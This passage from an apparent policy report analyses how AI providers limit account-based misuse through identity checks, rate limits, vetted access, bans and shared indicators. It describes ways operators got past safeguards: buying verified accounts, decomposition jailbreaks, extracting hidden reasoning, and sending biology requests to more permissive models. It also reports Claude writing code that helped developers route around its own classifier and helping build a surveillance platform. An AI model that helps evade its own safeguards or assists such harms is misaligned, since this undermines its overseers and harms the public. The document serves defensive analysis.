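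If every account cost $50, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have cost $269,000, or about 90 cents for each of the 300,000 requests. Zhipu's 273 accounts would have cost $13,650, or less than two cents per exchange. A higher account price therefore adds the most per request to campaigns that send few requests through each account, which are the ones rate limits miss. An operator could respond by sending more through each account, but those accounts would then start to hit the rate limit, and a content monitor would have more evidence about each one.

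### Identity checks

Qian reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, they need a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

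People without a current physical ID cannot pass Anthropic's identity check, because the company does not accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. Users can also fail because of a blurred photo, although they get several attempts. Those who pass may still be denied access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that they passed the company's check but were still refused its advanced models, with no explanation and no second attempt. These few complaints don't show how often this happens.

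The best public evidence that identity checks work is that an identity-verified account costs more than a hundred times as much as a phone number. These are different products, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the checks are a real obstacle. Advertisements for verified accounts also show that operators can still get past the checks by buying one. Other platforms have the same problem. For example, DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a site selling TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name registration.

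Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America to recruit real people to complete the checks. On an earlier black market, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for the Worldcoin identity project sold for under $30 each. Antipov repeats a viral story about a man who rode across Indonesia paying villagers to verify Claude accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed that he sold any. If such recruitment is common, part of the burden of the checks falls on the people whose faces and documents the sellers use.

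Persona counted more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, according to Antipov. That figure indicates how common attempted fraud is, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic has not published how many accounts fail its checks or how many operators return with new ones.

The timing of an identity check matters as much as the identification it requires. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail. This spares most honest customers, but an operator who faces a check can abandon the account. If a new one needs only a phone number, the operator loses a few cents and whatever history the old account had. A check at registration would make every replacement expensive, but it would also mean asking every honest newcomer for a passport.

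OpenAI's approach falls between the two. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reports that OpenAI plans to require ID from organisations that want its most advanced models, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, and an operator who wanted 3,500 within 90 days would need 3,500 people's IDs. Customers who don't need those models avoid the check. The limit may inconvenience consultants who set up accounts for several clients. OpenAI has not published evidence of its effect on abuse.

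### Choosing what to count

A provider can also limit requests by something that several accounts share, such as a payment card. If it allowed 500 requests a day per card, an operator with 3,500 accounts on 35 cards could send 17,500 requests a day, instead of the 1.75 million possible if the same limit applied to each account. People whose employer or parent pays for several accounts with one card would also have to share one allowance. The method works only if cards are harder to get than accounts, and Lenhard describes merchants who sell virtual cards in bulk, as well as abuse involving prepaid and stolen cards. No provider in these sources has published a test of such a limit.

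Limits per network address cause more trouble for honest users. Snowflake, a service that helps people get around internet censorship, considered limiting how often each address could request a connection. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) reports simulations in which fewer attacking requests made the network much harder to map. The project still decided against a limit, because many people can share an address and honest users often need several attempts to connect. An AI provider has better identifiers than Snowflake, so it has even less reason to rely on addresses.

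A limit on each cluster of linked accounts addresses the use of multiple accounts most directly. If a provider linked the 3,500 accounts into ten clusters and allowed each cluster 5,000 requests a day, the operator could send 50,000. New accounts would not raise that total unless the provider failed to link them. The main drawback is that the limit also restricts businesses that spread work over several accounts and customers the provider has linked by mistake. A customer linked by mistake loses some speed but keeps the account, so a provider can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

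There is little direct evidence for cluster limits. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested suggests that counting requests across accounts in real time is feasible, but they used its clusters to decide what to review, not to limit anyone. Those clusters can include unrelated users who ask similar questions, so limiting a cluster can be closer to limiting a topic.

A topic limit caps requests on a sensitive subject, such as finding software vulnerabilities. If the cap applies to the whole service, an operator can use up the allowance and lock out honest specialists, perhaps deliberately. If it applies to each account, the operator can again get a larger allowance by adding accounts. In the closest test, a defence in Sun and colleagues' study counted requests across all users. It stopped every attack but also blocked 22% of matching honest requests.

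### Slow starts and limits on flagged requests

A slow start gives new accounts a low limit that rises as they build up a history. Anthropic may place new organisations in an Evaluation tier, with limits below its published ones, and describes this as part of its defence against fraud. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, deposits and purchases don't raise an organisation's tier, although linking a Team subscription to claim its monthly credits moves the organisation to at least the Build tier.

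Low starting limits are most useful against replacement accounts. If new accounts could send only 20 requests a day, 3,500 of them could send 70,000 requests, and Alibaba would have needed 150,000 accounts to maintain its peak. But an operator can wait for accounts to age before using them heavily, and a stolen key may belong to an account that is years old. Moonshot's six requests a day per account would fit within almost any starting limit. Among honest customers, new businesses that need high capacity immediately lose the most.

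Anthropic has not published results for its Evaluation tier. Sun and colleagues prove that if honest users' new accounts look the same as the attacker's, stronger protection must block more honest users.

A provider can instead limit how many flagged requests an account may make. Suppose it suspends an account after five flags in a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user with 100 requests a day would almost never reach five. A chemist might, since an early Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged 26% of expert-level exam questions. At that rate, 20 questions would produce about five flags. The provider could give verified specialists a higher limit, or count only severe flags.

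This kind of limit works well against automated attacks that need many failed attempts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that took 660,000 queries to develop against one classifier system. The paper acknowledges that the attack produced many flags and that many services would ban the accounts involved under realistic conditions. Assuming that half the queries drew a flag and each account was banned after five flags, the attacker would need 66,000 accounts, which would cost about $20,000 at 30 cents each and $3.3 million at $50. The calculation shows how a flag limit and the price of an account reinforce each other.

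Flag limits do much less against decomposition. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who learned only whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who did not adapt. On types of task that the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second, so a provider that waited for five flags would act too late.

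### Aims that need volume and aims that don't

How much a rate limit helps depends mostly on how many answers the operator needs. The next table applies a hypothetical limit of 200 requests a day to seven request totals.

| Aim | Requests | Time with 10 accounts | Time with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete a harmful task split into four pieces | 4 | minutes | minutes |
| Collect examples that improved a small model at maths | 3,000 | 1.5 days | under a day |
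| Test ways to extract Claude's reasoning | 12,000 | 6 days | under a day |
| Relay requests as Moonshot did for ten days | 300,000 | 150 days | 1.5 days |
| Develop the automated attack described above | 660,000 | 330 days | 3.3 days |
| Run the fake dating profiles for two weeks | 2.36 million | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| Match Alibaba's total for May to July | 151 million | 207 years | 2.1 years |

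Limits work best in the lower rows, where an operator without thousands of accounts would have to give up or wait for years. Spam belongs there too, because each message is worth so little that an extra cent per message can remove the profit. The dating-app studio sent about 170,000 messages a day, so under this limit it would have needed at least 840 accounts at a time.

It is harder to tell how much rate limits help against distillation. In the research that Khilar draws on, training a very small model on 3,000 questions and answers raised its score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points. Anthropic also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Cutting a campaign's traffic by 80% may therefore reduce its value by much less than 80%, particularly if the operator keeps the most useful requests. But copying a wide range of abilities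 from a leading model probably takes far more than 3,000 examples.

Rate limits do almost nothing against the attacks at the top of the table. Sun and colleagues' harmful tasks had about four pieces each, so using a separate account for each piece would cost about $1.20 in phone numbers, or $200 with identity-verified accounts at $50 each. Neither cost would deter someone planning a serious attack. Claude drafted the virus researcher's grant application in about an hour, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also prevent ordinary work. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider facing such attackers needs a reliable way to link identities, a cost for new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

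### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

For these aims, a provider can restrict the capability to customers it has checked in advance. OpenAI asks members of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, for additional identification and details of their professional use. The company says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and combines them with its other safeguards.

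Daybreak has two tiers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says most companies should start with Daybreak Blue, which is for approved work on their own defences. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work and requires separate approval. The eligibility checks for individuals include OpenAI's requirements for identity verification and hardware security keys, which are physical devices that confirm a login. These keys should make an approved account harder to steal, but they can't stop its owner from misusing it or submitting requests for someone else.

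Applying for access burdens honest users more than an ordinary identity check does, but fewer people have to do it. Applicants have to explain their work, and incomplete forms can cause delays. OpenAI warns that approval for one product or workspace does not necessarily carry over to another. Independent researchers and small firms may find it harder than large companies to show a professional need, even when their work is just as legitimate.

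The public evidence for vetted access is encouraging but limited. Anthropic had not seen any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. All the campaigns in its September report targeted generally available models. Restricted access may have kept distillers out, but they also had less reason to try because strong public models were much easier to reach. Anthropic may also have missed some attempts.

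The argument for vetting is strongest in biology, where the same answer can help a drug developer or a weapons programme. Two researchers in the September report used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and it largely did not interfere with their work. Anthropic now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Such a programme would have let the company assess the researchers' institutions before Claude answered their questions. Vetting would not help with many everyday requests, such as a résumé or a small programming task, because a provider can't reasonably restrict them to approved customers.

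## Removing a network and checking whether it stays out

Vetting and rate limits reduce what an operator can do, but a provider that discovers a network of accounts still has to decide how to respond. It can ban each account as soon as investigators identify it, or keep watching and then remove the whole network at once. It can also demand identification, or leave the accounts open and make the answers less useful to the operator.

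### Banning at once or waiting

An immediate ban stops the accounts' activity, but it also shows the operator which accounts the provider has recognised. The operator may work out how they were detected by comparing them with the accounts that weren't banned. If the provider waits, the operator carries on as usual and investigators can find more of the network.

Suppose each account in a network of 1,000 sends 200 requests a day, and investigators have found 300 of the accounts. If the provider bans those 300 and needs another 20 days to find the rest, the other 700 send 2.8 million requests in that time. If it waits five days, finds 950 accounts and bans them together, the network sends a million requests during the wait and the remaining 50 accounts send 150,000 over the next 15 days. Waiting cuts the total by more than half, and in this example any wait of up to 13 days would result in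 fewer requests than an immediate ban.

The example assumes that the operator doesn't replace banned accounts. If the operator restores the network to full strength three days after a ban, the totals over the 20 days are 3.8 million requests with an immediate ban and 3.4 million with a five-day wait, a difference of only about 10%. Waiting therefore helps much more when the operator will find it hard to rebuild the network.

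How long a provider should wait before banning accounts also depends on what the accounts are doing. A distiller who gets five more days collects more training examples, which harms the provider but nobody else immediately. A hacker may need only a few hours. In one intrusion that Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that sees an attack like this should stop it at once, even if it then loses sight of the rest of the network. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them.

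A provider can learn a lot by watching a campaign. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of the process from data collection to launch. Anthropic does not say whether it delayed any bans to get that view. If it did, the delay allowed MiniMax to collect some of its 13 million exchanges.

Anthropic can act against all of an organisation's access at once if it first attributes the proxy accounts to that organisation. This requires waiting, yet its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours. Both approaches can work if software handles familiar campaigns and investigators handle new ones, but Anthropic does not explain how it chooses between them.

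Removing one organisation's accounts leaves the proxy service free to supply others, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the accounts were attributed to the right organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign began in the first week of July, so it could have run for up to three months before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI connected parts of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

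When the links between accounts are uncertain, an identity check gives wrongly linked customers a way to keep their accounts, but it warns the operator just as a ban does.

### Making the answers less useful

The remaining option is to show customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text it produces while working through a problem. Distillers particularly want the full reasoning, so withholding it makes every request less valuable to them, even from accounts that nobody has detected. OpenAI tested the value of this text by training copies of one small model on either the full reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's November 2026 account of its defences.

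Claude also summarises its reasoning now. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around an earlier protection by saving Claude's coded reference to its hidden reasoning and getting Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. Anthropic introduced another safeguard, called preserved thinking, with its Fable 5.1 model. It stops new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before the reasoning, which attackers often edit to make Claude reveal what it should hide.

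In internal tests that OpenAI published, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). An operator would need about two attempts per success against the older model and 500 against the newer one. If an attempt cost ten cents, one piece of reasoning would go from about 19 cents to $50. The failed attempts would also give the provider hundreds of chances to notice the operator.

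Real operators may do better than this average suggests. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, whereas the unnamed lab in Anthropic's September report tried more than 12,000 techniques and used only those that worked. If 0.2% of them had worked, the lab would still have had 24 to build on.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further and advise companies that suspect malicious distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the operator gains less from them. They also warn that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so this may not work for long.

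Secretly altered answers are also unfair to customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. Banned customers know something has happened and can appeal, but customers who receive slightly worse code or analysis may never find out, and may pass the errors on to their own users. Summaries are better because the provider can apply them openly to everyone, although honest developers then lose information that would help them understand a model's mistakes.

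None of this helps when the operator wants the answer itself. The dating-app studio didn't need Claude's reasoning and could send Claude's messages to victims unchanged.

### What happened after real bans

Operators with many accounts usually came back. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The speed suggests that the second pool was already running and that the ban had missed a large part of the network. Because a proxy service has several customers, it may be able to keep spare accounts busy until one customer suddenly needs more. Anthropic does not say how long the interruption lasted. Just Security, a US law and policy website, writes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours in Anthropic's earlier distillation cases, but Anthropic's February disclosure gives no time.

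Anthropic gives the most detail about the virus-research platform. In May 2026 it banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid users' locations, and informed the authorities and other affected AI labs. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the scientists who used the platform could still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

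The original classifier had worked, but the operator mainly learned from the ban to keep the most revealing requests away from it. The developers changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude anyway. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

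Zhipu's case shows displacement, in which an operator moves to another model or service. When its employees gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best model, they picked two models whose safeguards they judged weaker. They directed the main attack at a model from an American competitor of Anthropic and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers.

Pushing a user onto a weaker model can still be a success. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a newer model could have provided. The estimate is the company's own, but it is consistent with those models' limited abilities.

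A ban sometimes comes too late to stop the harm. One subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account and ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform runs on AI models inside Mali and kept working. Anthropic could have limited the harm only by noticing the project earlier.

Anthropic expects some operators to return and prepares for it. After banning a man in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, it built detectors based on how he worked. He would find that harder to change than an email address. Anthropic reports no attempt by him to return, though that could also mean the detectors missed one.

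### Tasks divided among several providers

When an operator uses several AI services, each provider sees only part of the evidence. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* describes a strong model writing secure code and a weaker one then editing it to add vulnerabilities. The strong model's provider sees a request that any careful programmer might make, and it cannot detect the second step by monitoring only its own service. On some of the paper's tasks, combinations of models succeeded about ten times as often as single models.

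The dating-app studio divided its work similarly. Alongside Claude, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make video calls. A third model edited the profile pictures. The image model's provider might have seen only a customer who needed a lot of portraits. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI labs and sent details of the apps to Apple and Google, which run the stores where victims could download them.

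OpenAI reported the same pattern in a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. By February 2026, OpenAI was warning that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. If one of those models runs on the operator's own computers, no provider can see that part of the work.

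### What sharing has achieved and what limits it

Companies can fill some of these gaps by exchanging indicators, such as network addresses, domain names or descriptions of an operator's methods. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned operator who had returned to OpenAI's service, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya in batches of exactly 50. The operation was minor and showed no sign of a real audience, but it is a clear public example of one provider's evidence leading to a removal at another.

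The main formal channel for sharing information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve detection or build profiles of threat actors.

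The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. It does not give the number of indicators shared or name any network removed because of them, so the benefit is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure it.

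The Frontier Model Forum's membership is one limit on sharing. Its June 2026 testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists the same six companies. The security agencies' advisory says Chinese companies also copied Grok, whose developer, xAI, is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. It already includes three large cloud providers, whose customer records could help identify accounts sold through them.

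The Forum also deliberately restricts its agreement to the most serious risks specific to advanced AI, and romance fraud does not fit easily into any of the agreement's three categories. The narrow scope makes the exchange more manageable, but companies have to share much everyday misuse through separate contacts.

Competition law may also discourage AI companies from sharing information. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, US regulators said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, unless the information reveals business details or affects prices. FDD believes this has made AI companies cautious. The Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure compliance, and its members do share some information, so the law is not a complete barrier. But a cautious lawyer would remove details about customers and prices, which are among the best evidence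 against a reseller.

The Forum adds that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, or if taking part could require them to file formal incident reports. It also warns against sharing too much low-value material. Suppose five partners each send a provider 2,000 indicators a day, and a tenth of these match a customer. That creates 1,000 more cases a day, which would occupy about ten reviewers at five minutes per case. A badly designed exchange could help overload the review queues it was meant to relieve.

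Many indicators also go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Proxy services can replace addresses and emails just as easily. Descriptions of behaviour last longer, but they are harder to share without exposing what customers wrote.

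If one provider wrongly links an honest customer to a network and shares that finding, others may ban the customer without seeing the original evidence. In the European Union, the customer may be able to challenge such a ban under the Digital Services Act, and the provider that issued it would then have to defend a decision based on another provider's records.

Governments have mostly encouraged sharing so far. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, describes the April White House memo on distillation (NSTM-4) as one of the government's first steps. The September advisory went further and urged AI companies, cloud platforms and services that route requests between models to compare their records. It warned that operators switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so a ban by one company achieves little if the others don't know about it. OpenAI has since asked Congress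 for new legislation and stronger export controls, according to 新智元.

### Measuring whether a removal worked

OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less material, higher costs and slower progress. Those effects are a better basis for judging enforcement than the number of bans. The next table applies five proposed measures to the virus-research platform, because Anthropic describes in unusual detail what happened after the bans.

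| Measure | How to calculate it | Virus-research platform after the May 2026 bans |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught in the first action | Accounts banned, divided by all accounts later found to have been active that day | Unpublished, but incomplete: users kept access through zero-retention partners |
| Days until return | Days from the ban to the operator's next request | "Within days"; exact number unpublished |
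| Cost of return | Operator's cost per request afterwards, minus the cost before | Fresh identities and new subscriptions; amount unpublished |
| Displacement | Share of the operator's requests that moved to other models or services | Biology requests sent to more permissive models; share unpublished |
| Wrongful bans | Share of banned accounts with no connection to the operator | Unpublished |

The removal did badly on the first two measures, since it left some users connected and kept the developers out for only a short time. The result on the fourth was mixed because Claude received fewer dangerous requests, but other models probably received more. The platform had begun sending such requests elsewhere before the ban. Outsiders cannot judge the removal on cost or wrongful bans.

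A provider should calculate the first measure again after a month or so. If it bans 950 accounts out of 1,000 it knows about, it appears to have caught 95%. If investigators later find another 200 that were active on the same day, the true figure is at most 79%.

The second measure has a similar weakness, because an operator who returns unnoticed looks the same as one who never returned. A provider should therefore report that it detected no return within, say, 30 days, and explain how it checked. Partners can help by reporting when they see the same operator claim to have access again.

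Comparing the operator's traffic before and after the ban combines these two measures. If a network sent 100,000 requests a day before the ban, disappeared for three days and then returned at 60,000 a day, it sent 1.62 million requests in the 30 days after the ban instead of 3 million. The ban prevented 46% of the traffic, a useful result even though the operator returned.

The cost of return is the hardest to observe, but a provider can estimate it from the price of accounts and the number of requests each sends before it is banned. The provider can also try to raise that cost after removing a network. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card in early November 2026. OpenAI's published results do not separate the effect of these limits from that of its bans.

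Appeals are a poor guide to the rate of wrongful bans because many people never file one. It is better to have someone who was not involved in the original decisions review a random sample of bans. If 4 of 200 sampled bans are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%.

OpenAI's recent bans show why outsiders would want such a figure. On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained that the company had closed their accounts without warning. Some were paying $200 a month, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). 机器之心 found that many of those affected had resold or shared access, but others said they had used their accounts only for themselves. These complaints are weak evidence, since resellers also have reason to claim innocence. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and took 11 days to apologise and restore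 the account.

### Why the number of bans is a poor measure

OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in coordinated networks in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and the rate rose noticeably over the summer. These figures are evidence of effort, but more bans could mean better detection, more misuse, more mistaken bans, or the same operators returning more often.

Suppose an operator needs 1,000 working accounts. If one provider bans them all and the operator stays away for the rest of the month, the provider records 1,000 bans. If a second provider bans each account after a day and the operator immediately replaces it, the provider records 30,000 bans and the traffic never stops. A third provider might make accounts so expensive that the operator never signs up, and record no bans. The second provider may still do some good by making the operator pay for 30,000 accounts, depending on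 what each one costs.

The count also gives every account the same weight, so removing Alibaba's first pool counts almost 5,000 times as much as banning the developer of Mali's surveillance platform. Alibaba continued through its second pool, and the platform in Mali kept running.
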